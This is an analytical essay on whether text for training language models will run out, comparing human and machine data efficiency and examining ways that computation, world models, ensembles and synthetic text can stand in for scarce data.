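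The forecast period has begun as of late 2026, but the disclosed figures don't show that the text has run out. When the group made its forecast, the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, and the group expected them to grow about 2.4 times a year. At that pace they would now hold about 90 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion is well short of this, and slightly less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen 3 in 2025. If growth resumed at 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's figure, a training run would reach the low estimate of 100 trillion tokens in late 2027, 300 trillion around the end of 2028, and the high estimate in 2030.

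Some closed models may have been trained on more data. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year. But the disclosed totals include synthetic data and repeats, so developers have used less human text than those totals.

Progress wouldn't stop as soon as developers had used all the public text. They could keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. The infinite-size calculation gives a similar answer. An infinite model trained on 300 trillion tokens would match a compute-optimal one trained on seven times as much text, which would need about fifty times the computation of a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion.

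Private messages and social media posts might roughly double or triple the raw stock, but the group expects that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate people's privacy, and several competing companies control the data.

### Data made to order

Paying people to write ordinary text is too expensive to help much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead pay for small amounts of material that the web lacks. For example, the web has plenty of finished contracts and spreadsheets but few records of how people produced them.

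Some of this material is expert demonstrations. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites job listings from the suppliers Mercor and Surge for lawyers to write realistic merger documents and consultants to write market research. Demonstrations matter partly because they can raise a model's success rate on a new kind of task from almost zero to a level where reinforcement learning is useful.

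Developers also buy or build practice environments, where a model attempts a task and receives a score. An environment for bookkeeping might contain a copy of an accounting program, a folder of invoices that includes two duplicates, an instruction to close the month's accounts, and a program that checks the final balances. People have to design the task and the check, but the model can then practise without them.

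DeepSeek-V4's developers made a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist learned first from high-quality examples in its field and then from practice, through reinforcement learning. Finally, a single model learned to reproduce what all the specialists could do.

Patel says the industry that supplies expert data and environments earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. He gives no source or breakdown, so these figures are only a rough indication. Even so, the industry can't be adding much to the volume of text. If $2 billion a year went entirely to experts who earned $50 an hour and typed 40 words a minute without stopping, they would produce about 120 billion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data.

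Practice multiplies this material, if Patel's unsourced figure of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task is right. Suppose experts write 10,000 tasks of 2,000 tokens each, and a model makes 1,000 attempts at each task, using 20,000 tokens per attempt:

human data: 10,000 × 2,000 = 20 million tokens

experience: 10,000 × 1,000 × 20,000 = 200 billion tokens

The model would generate 10,000 tokens of practice for every human-written token. It could therefore get enough experience even if human text is scarce, as long as someone can write the tasks and a program can score the attempts.

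Patel thinks such data drives recent progress more than better algorithms do. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't copy its hidden training techniques from them. The short gap is weak evidence, though, because laboratories also publish techniques and discover them independently. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to the network's design, together with better training and data, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2.

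This preparation can be worthwhile even if the model learns very inefficiently, because a company trains it once and can then use it in billions of sessions. That works best for tasks that many customers share, and less well for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among those jobs, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

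## Do people really learn from far less data?

Running short of text would matter less if language models could learn from as little data as people seem to. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel puts the difference at nearly a millionfold. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. His other examples are physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but Waymo and Tesla have needed enormous amounts of driving data. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't enabled robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

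### Checking the numbers

Patel's word count is reasonable. Eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day come to about 99,000 hours, so

99,000 hours × 2,000 words per hour ≈ 200 million words

That is about 270 million tokens, at four tokens for every three words. The ratio then depends on which person and which model we compare:

| Person | Language received | Language model | Training tokens | Ratio |
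|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 18 | 270 million tokens | Patel's range, low end | 10 trillion | 37,000 |
| Adult of 18 | 270 million tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 120,000 |
| Adult of 18 | 270 million tokens | Patel's range, high end | 300 trillion | 1.1 million |
| Child of 13 | 133 million tokens | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 110,000 |
| Child of 5 | 67 million tokens | GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 4,500 |

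The comparison with a 13-year-old comes from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which describes the gap as a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, although its own figures differ by a factor of about 100,000. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

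GPT-3 could already write fluent English in 2020. A newer model trained on a hundred times as much text can also answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry and write in dozens of languages. Nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. Comparing a model's whole training set with all the language an adult has encountered therefore counts both the text the model needed to learn what the adult can do and the text it needed for everything else.

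The ratio for driving varies even more, depending on whose miles are counted. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, about 450,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, about 17 million times as far.

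Patel says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude if we count the teenager's first 16 years as training. Those years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's driving record comes to 333 million hours, or 3,800 times as much, which fits his claim. Waymo's comes to 9 million hours, only about 100 times as much, though the billions of miles it has driven in simulation could raise that to 1,000 times or more.

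Mileage also keeps growing as long as the cars carry passengers, whether or not the system still needs the practice. The skill levels differ here too. In the analysis that Fortune described, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A teenager with 20 hours' practice is unlikely to drive that safely.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random parameters. Perhaps we should include our ancestors' experience when we compare how much data people and language models learn from.

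Whatever evolution learned about building brains has to reach the child mostly through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took up a whole byte. The smaller figure strengthens his argument. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters fill 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each, over 2,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has roughly one bit for every 20,000 synapses, which is too little to store anything like a trained network.

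Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions. A baby would then inherit something closer to a training program than to a trained model. Inherited drives could be part of that program. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play almost never scores, and ordinary reinforcement learning programs made no progress. Programs with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations did much better. A drive like curiosity takes little space to describe and can greatly reduce the experience needed to learn.

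The genome can hold far less information than a trained network, but more than the words a child hears. A good predictor can guess much of any English text, which leaves about 4 bits of new information per token. By that measure, the 270 million tokens a child hears while growing up contain about 1.1 billion bits, less than a fifth of what the genome can hold. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but if a tenth of it did, that tenth would hold more than half as much information as all those words. The size argument therefore rules out inherited parameters, but it doesn't show that inheritance contributes little.

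### What children see and hear

Children also learn from everything around them, and words are a tiny part of it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the rest in 2024. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million ≈ 1,150 terabytes

A language model's 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, came to 20 terabytes. By this count the four-year-old had received 57 times as much data as the model.

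Two of his assumptions are too generous. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. With a million fibres per eye, that is 10 bits per fibre each second, not the 10 bytes he assumed. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second might add only 20% of new information. The table extends both versions to age 12 and compares them with 40 trillion tokens, near the top of what developers have disclosed.

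| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second from both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Waking seconds by age 12 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Visual data | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| 40 trillion tokens at two bytes each | 80 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | 50 | about 4 |

If we count only the 4 bits of new information in each token, the text shrinks to 20 terabytes and the ratio rises to 15. But then we should also remove the predictable part of vision, which might be most of it. A child who looks at a living-room wall for a minute sees almost the same picture throughout.

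Patel's own estimate, with the senses included, is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. One way to get such a figure is to sample a child's vision as a model might process video, with one picture a second and 256 tokens for each picture. Twelve years then come to 51 billion tokens. Depending on the method, the same pair of eyes has supplied either 15 times as much data as the text corpus or about 800 times less. (Steven Byrnes makes the fair point that the leading models also train on images, which belong on their side of the scale.)

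Patel gives a reply that doesn't depend on the units: people who have been blind or deaf from birth may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He cites no study, though for blindness the observation is hard to dispute. Byrnes extends the argument to people who are both deaf and blind. He believes vision makes up more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. By that estimate, the corrected 300 terabytes would fall to about 3 without vision, less than the text corpus on either count. The volume of visual data therefore can't be what makes people learn so efficiently.

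Experience beyond words could still matter. Three terabytes is over 20,000 times as much data as the words. A blind child handles objects, moves around and learns what happens when a cup tips over, whereas a text-only model can learn about cups only from text. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but this is less certain because sign languages are full languages, and a signing family can expose a child to as much language as a speaking one.

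### Bigger brains

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with a rough guess of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but if it is worth one, the brain is 20 times larger than the model.

According to the Chinchilla formula, greater model size alone can't close the gap. A model 17 times the compute-optimal size needs about a quarter as much text, and even an infinitely large one needs a seventh. A 120,000-fold gap would therefore shrink to about 30,000-fold for a brain-sized model, and to no less than 17,000-fold for a model of any size. These estimates apply only to standard networks trained in the standard way, and Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

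Size could explain more in driving, because under the formula, shrinking a model raises its data needs much more than enlarging it lowers them. In the corrected version, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times as much text to match it, and a model a seventh of its size could never match it. The network that steers a car has to run on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. If driving follows a similar law, some of those billions of miles make up for the network's small size.

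### Knowledge that people bring

Adults rarely learn anything without prior knowledge. When Dubey and colleagues masked the main visual cues in their platform game, people took more than ten times as long to finish it. Even then, players still expected objects to persist and actions to have effects, and they knew how to find their way around a space.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a game-playing program, which then learned simple video games about as quickly as people do. Together with the previous experiment, this suggests that much of the human advantage in such games comes from what players already know.

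But if prior knowledge makes learners fast, a pretrained language model should learn quickly too, since it has read more than any person. Patel argues that it doesn't. An educated programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an AI company hires hundreds of experts to teach a trained model each further skill.

In-context learning can be very fast. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once, and it will follow a codebase's conventions within a session. But what it learned about the codebase is lost when the session ends unless someone supplies the same material again, whereas a programmer would still remember it a month later.

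The quick learning also works best when a new task combines things the model already does well. Developers have used a lot of practice data to teach models long jobs that pretraining barely covered. It is harder to say how much they needed, because Patel's evidence is mostly job listings and company revenues, which reflect what developers choose to buy. A company with millions of customers wants its model to handle unusual cases as well, and may find it cheaper to order more data than to work out the minimum it needs.

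### Language models on a child's budget

Some researchers avoid this guesswork by giving models about as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits contestants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The rules allow ten passes over the text and any amount of computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). For the fourth round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a division covering English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

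A standard test is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs near the gate are barking" and "The dogs near the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
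| Subword Segmental BabyLM (2026) | 100 million | 78% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | not applicable | close to 90% |
| Adults' combined answers | not applicable | 96% |

The 78% comes from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), whose models learn during training how to split words into tokens. Most of the other scores come from Bazin and colleagues' review of the first three rounds and related work. GPT-BERT, from the second round, had the best BLiMP score they found.

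GPT-BERT scored only five points higher with ten times as much text, so it had learned most of what the test measures from the first 10 million words. It had some advantages over a child. It learned partly by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, which a listener can't do. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, which a larger language model wrote after learning from far more than 100 million words. Only about a tenth of the text was speech addressed to children.

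Models do much worse on constructions that are rare in what children hear. One example is turning "The girl who is laughing can swim" into a question. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives "Is the girl who laughing can swim?" Children learn instead to move the main clause's auxiliary, which gives "Can the girl who is laughing swim?" Short sentences such as "She can swim" fit both rules, so they don't help a learner choose. Models trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to follow the main-clause rule. In another study, models with the GPT-2 design barely beat chance on such questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

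Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children hear too little evidence to work out rules like this, so they must be born with limits on the grammars they consider. Language models revived the dispute because they become fluent without any grammar built in. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results leave the question open. The models' failures don't rule out learning all of grammar from as much language as a child hears, but no model has shown that it's possible.

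They also found that the kind of text made little consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Ordering the text from easy to hard, as a child might encounter it, didn't reliably help either. If these models learned as children do, we would expect more realistic input to make some difference.

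Models trained only on text evidently learn grammar long before they learn how the world works. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* scored 55% on a test of basic facts about the physical and social world, where guessing scores 50%, and 22% on a test that involves tracking objects as they move, where guessing scores 20%. Children can also learn about cups and boxes by playing with them.

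The ten passes complicate the comparison, because they turn 100 million words into a billion words of practice. The challenge's organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues call this an unjustified assumption, since a child hears each sentence only once.

### Eight children and eight networks

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reports on *MIT Technology Review*'s interviews with researchers. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, whereas training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator". This was an expert's summary rather than a new experimental result, but a research group at Princeton had recently run a relevant experiment.

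Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues recorded life in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day during each child's first thousand days (*The Richness of Experience*, *Science*, November 2026). They then trained a separate network for each of eight children on the speech around that child, in the order the child heard it. The recordings contained 6 to 27 million words per child.

The networks started with random parameters and received sound instead of text, so they had no alphabet or spaces between words. One part of each network learned to sort the sound into 512 types of short unit, each lasting a fiftieth of a second. The other part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

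The network trained on recordings from a girl called Coral learned to distinguish 38 of 39 English speech sounds in about 15 months of recordings, and thousands of words in two years. On a standard list of 649 early words, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the matching child on average, based on parents' reports. With 30% of each day's recordings, Coral's network learned only 80 words from the list, and with 10% it learned none.

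That close match in timing is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate, update frequency and amount of replay separately for each child. *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) reports that with identical settings, the eight networks learned at almost the same pace, even though the children had learned at different paces. The more important finding is that the networks could learn so many words at all from so little speech.

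The networks couldn't do this in one hearing, however. At the end of each simulated day, the network went back over speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, in a rough imitation of how the brain seems to replay memories during sleep. Coral's network struggled to learn words with one to five exposures in total, and needed about 25 to 30. Since she heard around 10 million words a year, her network processed 250 to 300 million words for each year of speech.

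Raviv and colleagues made the task easier by transcribing the recordings and having a speech program read them aloud, which removed the noise and echoes of a real home. But the networks had no visual input, which made the task harder. A network could learn to predict how the word *ball* sounds without learning what a ball is.

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera on one child's head. The network learned to match some words to pictures of the right objects. Scientific American pointed out that this proves only that a machine can learn words this way, not that children do.

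### The part that survives

We can give machines every allowance that the scaling formulas offer, a factor of 7 for an infinitely large model and 16 for unlimited repetition, and see what remains of the gap between an adult and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

120,000 ÷ (7 × 16) ≈ 1,100

Nobody could build that model, and the two savings probably can't simply be multiplied together, so a real machine would save less. Some of the remaining thousandfold difference in data goes toward knowledge that no single person has. Inherited biases and experience other than language must account for some of the rest, but nobody yet has a good way to estimate how much.

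The gap is far smaller for particular skills. GPT-BERT scored within a few points of individual adults on ordinary English grammar after training on only about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard. Raviv's networks needed no more speech than the children to recognise the sounds of words, provided the networks could train on the same speech repeatedly.

Byrnes thinks such repetition is partly beside the point because a person who is replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new, so replay mostly replaces experience instead of adding to it. This objection is weaker for replay during sleep, when there is little new experience to miss. Replay does affect two of the measures differently, though, because it reduces the amount of human data needed but not the amount of practice.

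People still need far less data than AI systems to learn skills they must retain and use in unfamiliar situations, such as driving, handling objects or doing a new job. Prior experience doesn't fully explain the difference, because Byrnes argues that no known general algorithm learns to drive as quickly, even with comparable experience. People may learn quickly by working out how the world behaves and trying out actions in their heads. If so, a machine could replace some of its missing experience with computation.

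## Can computation take the place of data?

A machine can partly make up for missing data by doing more computation on the data it has. A game-playing program can learn how its game behaves and then practise on its own predictions. A language model can go over the same text many times or write variations on it, and several copies of the model can learn the text at once. This matters because the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Five years at those rates would bring a thousand times as much computation but only 16% more text.

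### Planning inside a learned model

AlphaZero searched with the exact rules of the game. DeepMind's MuZero searches in much the same way, but it has to learn what its moves lead to. Researchers call a learned simulator of this kind a world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero's from three functions:

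s = h(what the program sees)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s. Given that list and a possible action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next list, s′. The function f gives move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does. To consider a line of play five moves long, the search applies g five times without making any moves in the real game.

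Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five real moves. It penalises only errors in the reward, the value and the move probabilities. The list s therefore doesn't have to describe the whole screen, and the network can ignore a background that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, planning with its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's planning with the true rules, even when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. But longer searches help little once errors in the model's predictions outweigh what the search can find. On Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations barely helped, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

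The standard version of MuZero saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a version called MuZero Reanalyze, which used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. It repeatedly searched its old games with the latest network, which gave it better moves to learn from. Both versions made a million training updates in about 12 hours, so Reanalyze used 99% fewer frames but did more computation on each. The extra computation only partly made up for the missing data, as Reanalyze's median score was about 7 times that of a human tester, compared with 20 times for the standard version.

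### Two hours of Atari

Two hours of play is too little for MuZero, mainly because rewards are rare and teach the world model little about how the game works. EfficientZero, the 2021 program that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about, learns more from each move. After a real action, it compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the screen that appeared, so every frame helps train the world model, whether or not the program scored. KataGo's predictions of who would own each point on a Go board serve a similar purpose.

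*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved how the program uses old experience. Suppose that early in training the program reached a position in Breakout and missed the ball three seconds later. The stored record makes the position look bad, but a better player would have hit the ball. EfficientZero V2 searches again from that position with its current network and world model, and uses the average of the imagined results as the new value. It still uses recorded rewards early in training, when the world model is poor, and for recent games, in which it played about as well as it does now.

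The usual test covers 26 Atari games and allows 400,000 frames of each, just under two hours. A score of 0 means playing at random and 1 means matching a human tester:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

| Program | Year | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
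| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.09 | 1.95 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| BBF | 2023 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 1.29 | 2.43 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. Its mean score overstates its typical performance, since Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix contribute about half of the total. On Breakout, it scored nearly 14 times as well as the human tester. It reached less than 5% of the human level on Seaquest and about 0.1% on Private Eye. It scored zero on Freeway, where the player earns a point only after getting a chicken across a busy road.

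These failures show that a world model is limited by what the program has already seen. If the chicken never gets across the road, the program has no example from which to learn that crossing is rewarded, and searching its predictions for longer won't supply one. In games that require long exploration, the program still needs either more real experience or a better way of deciding what to try.

EfficientZero V2 also did well outside Atari. It outperformed DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose program, on 50 of 66 tasks, most of which involved controlling simulated bodies. Its lead narrowed when every program had more data, as we'd expect if its main advantage is learning from little data.

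### Diamonds from recordings

The video game Minecraft is a harder test, because each new world is different and progress takes very long sequences of actions. A player who wants a diamond has to gather wood, make tools, dig for stone and iron, and make better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data. Every copy the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. Larger versions of DreamerV3 generally needed less experience across the tests, as larger language models do.

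Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then removed the live play. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. This was about a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier VPT had used, and VPT never got a diamond from recordings alone. Training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
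2. The program learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would earn a reward.
3. It practised inside the world model, which generated the frames while the reward predictor kept score.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes over 20,000 actions in a row. Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the game during training, though that doesn't mean it can do it reliably. Only a small part of its training video needs to come with a record of the player's actions, so in principle a similar system could learn mostly from ordinary web videos, which have no such record. The researchers hope to use this approach for robots, because practising in the real world is slow and can be dangerous when a robot is only half-trained.

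DreamerV3 used a great deal of live experience and no human data. Dreamer 4 used thousands of hours of human data instead of live experience. Neither result shows that a program can learn with only a little of each.

### Imagined practice is still practice

Steven Byrnes objects to treating such programs as evidence that machines can learn from as little data as people do. He imagines being told that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules, and that the rest might as well have been "in its head". He would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games a very important part of understanding AlphaZero.

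He is right about what the number measures. An imagined game takes computation, just as AlphaZero's real ones did, and a method that needs 40 million games to master chess learns slowly whether those games are real or imagined. To compare learning methods, or to estimate how much computation training will take, we should count them all.

The distinction matters much more when real experience is hard to collect. Wang and colleagues mention a robot controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects in its hand. If 99 million of those could take place in a world model, the robot would finish sooner and drop fewer objects. For a forecaster who expects real-world experience to run short first, this saving matters most. But the world model must accurately represent friction, weight and grip, and so far the best results come from games.

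### Getting more out of the same text

Language models can't act in the text they learn from, but they can train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found that plain repetition soon stops helping. Kim and colleagues asked whether a developer with unlimited computation could do better. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about three quarters of what a person hears and reads by age 18.

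With the usual settings, too many passes or too many parameters made the models worse. They overfitted, which means that they learned accidental details of the training text that didn't help with new text. The researchers' first remedy was weight decay, which discourages large parameters, as the last term of AlphaZero's loss does. The best setting turned out to be as much as 30 times the usual strength. With this change, larger models kept getting better:

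L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term almost halves whenever the model doubles in size, a much faster fall than in the Chinchilla formula. But even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 3.43.

The other remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that learn separately and combine their predictions. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and at the following token the probabilities are reversed. Each model has an average loss of 0.92. If we average their probabilities, the pair gives each correct token 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Models that make different mistakes can therefore do better together than any of them alone. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

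Kim and colleagues measured the savings by calculating how much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. Their best single model did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, so 3.75 is the better guide to what they achieved.

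The computation was considerable. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, training them took

6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 370 times what a single 300-million-parameter model would need for one pass.

A method called distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble. The researchers had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary 300-million-parameter model. More surprisingly, a model trained on the original text and the output of a single model of the same size did better than the model that produced the output.

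Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2, which they trained further on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens, and their ensemble averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. Better settings account for part of this apparent saving of almost 18 times in data. With the same 4 billion tokens, updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

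The experiments that started from scratch used at most 1.6 billion tokens. The savings held roughly steady up to that point, and the fitted curves predict that they would continue. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20,000 times as much text, so applying the prediction at that scale is a very large extrapolation.

### The Slowrun record

The research company Q Labs turned the same problem into an open contest, called Slowrun, in which entrants train the best model they can on 100 million tokens of web text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what an ordinary model would learn from a billion tokens, ten times as much data. One of the entrants' techniques was to run some layers repeatedly. The model passes through layers 0 to 24, repeats layers 15 to 24 four more times, and then runs the last five, so it performs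 70 layers of computation with the parameters of 30.

By June the saving had reached 12.9 times. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) avoid training every member of the ensemble from scratch. They repeatedly raise the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, then lower it so that the model settles on a new one. Each cycle takes two passes over the text and produces a usable snapshot. Two training runs of 64 cycles each give 128 models.

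Each later snapshot also learns from the one before it. If the text reads "She poured the tea", an ordinary model learns only that "tea" was right. The previous snapshot may also give some probability to "coffee" and "water", so the next snapshot learns that these words would have been reasonable. Finally, a separate sample of text determines how much weight each snapshot gets in the combined prediction.

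| Method | Passes over the text | Loss | Saving in data | Average on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times | 64.4% |
| Snapshots | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times | 65.7% |
| Snapshots, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times | 66.0% |

The snapshot method matched the eight separate models after only about 56 passes, so most of its benefit was in computation. Going from 256 to 960 passes used almost four times as much training for a small further gain. The longest run processed 96 billion tokens in order to match an ordinary model trained on 1.29 billion:

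960 × 100 million ÷ 1.29 billion ≈ 74

That is 74 times as many tokens in order to use one-thirteenth of the text, and the models are larger than anyone would normally train on so little text. According to Q Labs, even Slowrun's one-hour category, which runs on eight high-end chips, allows 100 times the computation of an ordinary single pass.

A company that already uses tens of thousands of chips for months on one training run could not increase its computation 74-fold. Using more computation in place of data would make sense for a small, valuable collection of text, such as the records of a specialised trade. It would also become more attractive as computation gets cheaper.

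### Text that a model writes for itself

A model can also use computation to write more training text. Developers often get such text from a stronger model, but then the new model indirectly learns from the stronger model's data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this by having a model write new documents using only its own training collection. They found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the program that implements it, and trained the model to write one when given the other. Then they gave it ordinary documents and collected what it wrote. Given a forum post about good coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans.

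This can help because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. If two articles describe the same idea in different ways, the model isn't trained to connect them, as it would be if it learned to write one from the other.

In the largest test, three versions of a three-billion-parameter model each trained on a trillion tokens. The first had 50 billion tokens of real text and went through them 20 times. The second had the same real text, but 125 billion tokens generated by the model replaced some of the repeats. The third had 482 billion tokens of real text.

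| Training text | Average accuracy on six question-answering tests |
|---|---|
| 50 billion real tokens, repeated | 55.4% |
| The same, plus 125 billion synthetic tokens | 56.2% |
| 482 billion real tokens | 57.1% |

The synthetic text gave 48% of the improvement that came from having nearly ten times as much real text. In a smaller test with 200 billion training tokens, the share was 42%. Both are shares of small gains, though. On another measure, predicting new web text, the synthetic text gave only about a sixth of the improvement at the larger scale. Factual errors also appeared in 8.7% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

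Yang and colleagues gave all three models the same number of training tokens, but this leaves out some of the computation. The model that writes the new text has to start from one that has already been pretrained. If that model gets a full training run of its own, the total computation roughly doubles. Writing the 125 billion tokens adds only a few percent, since generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a study of models with up to 600 million parameters, also leaves the writing of paraphrases out of its training compute, on the grounds that it can happen separately from training. That's fair for measuring only how far scarce text can stretch, but the writing still uses chips that someone has to pay for.

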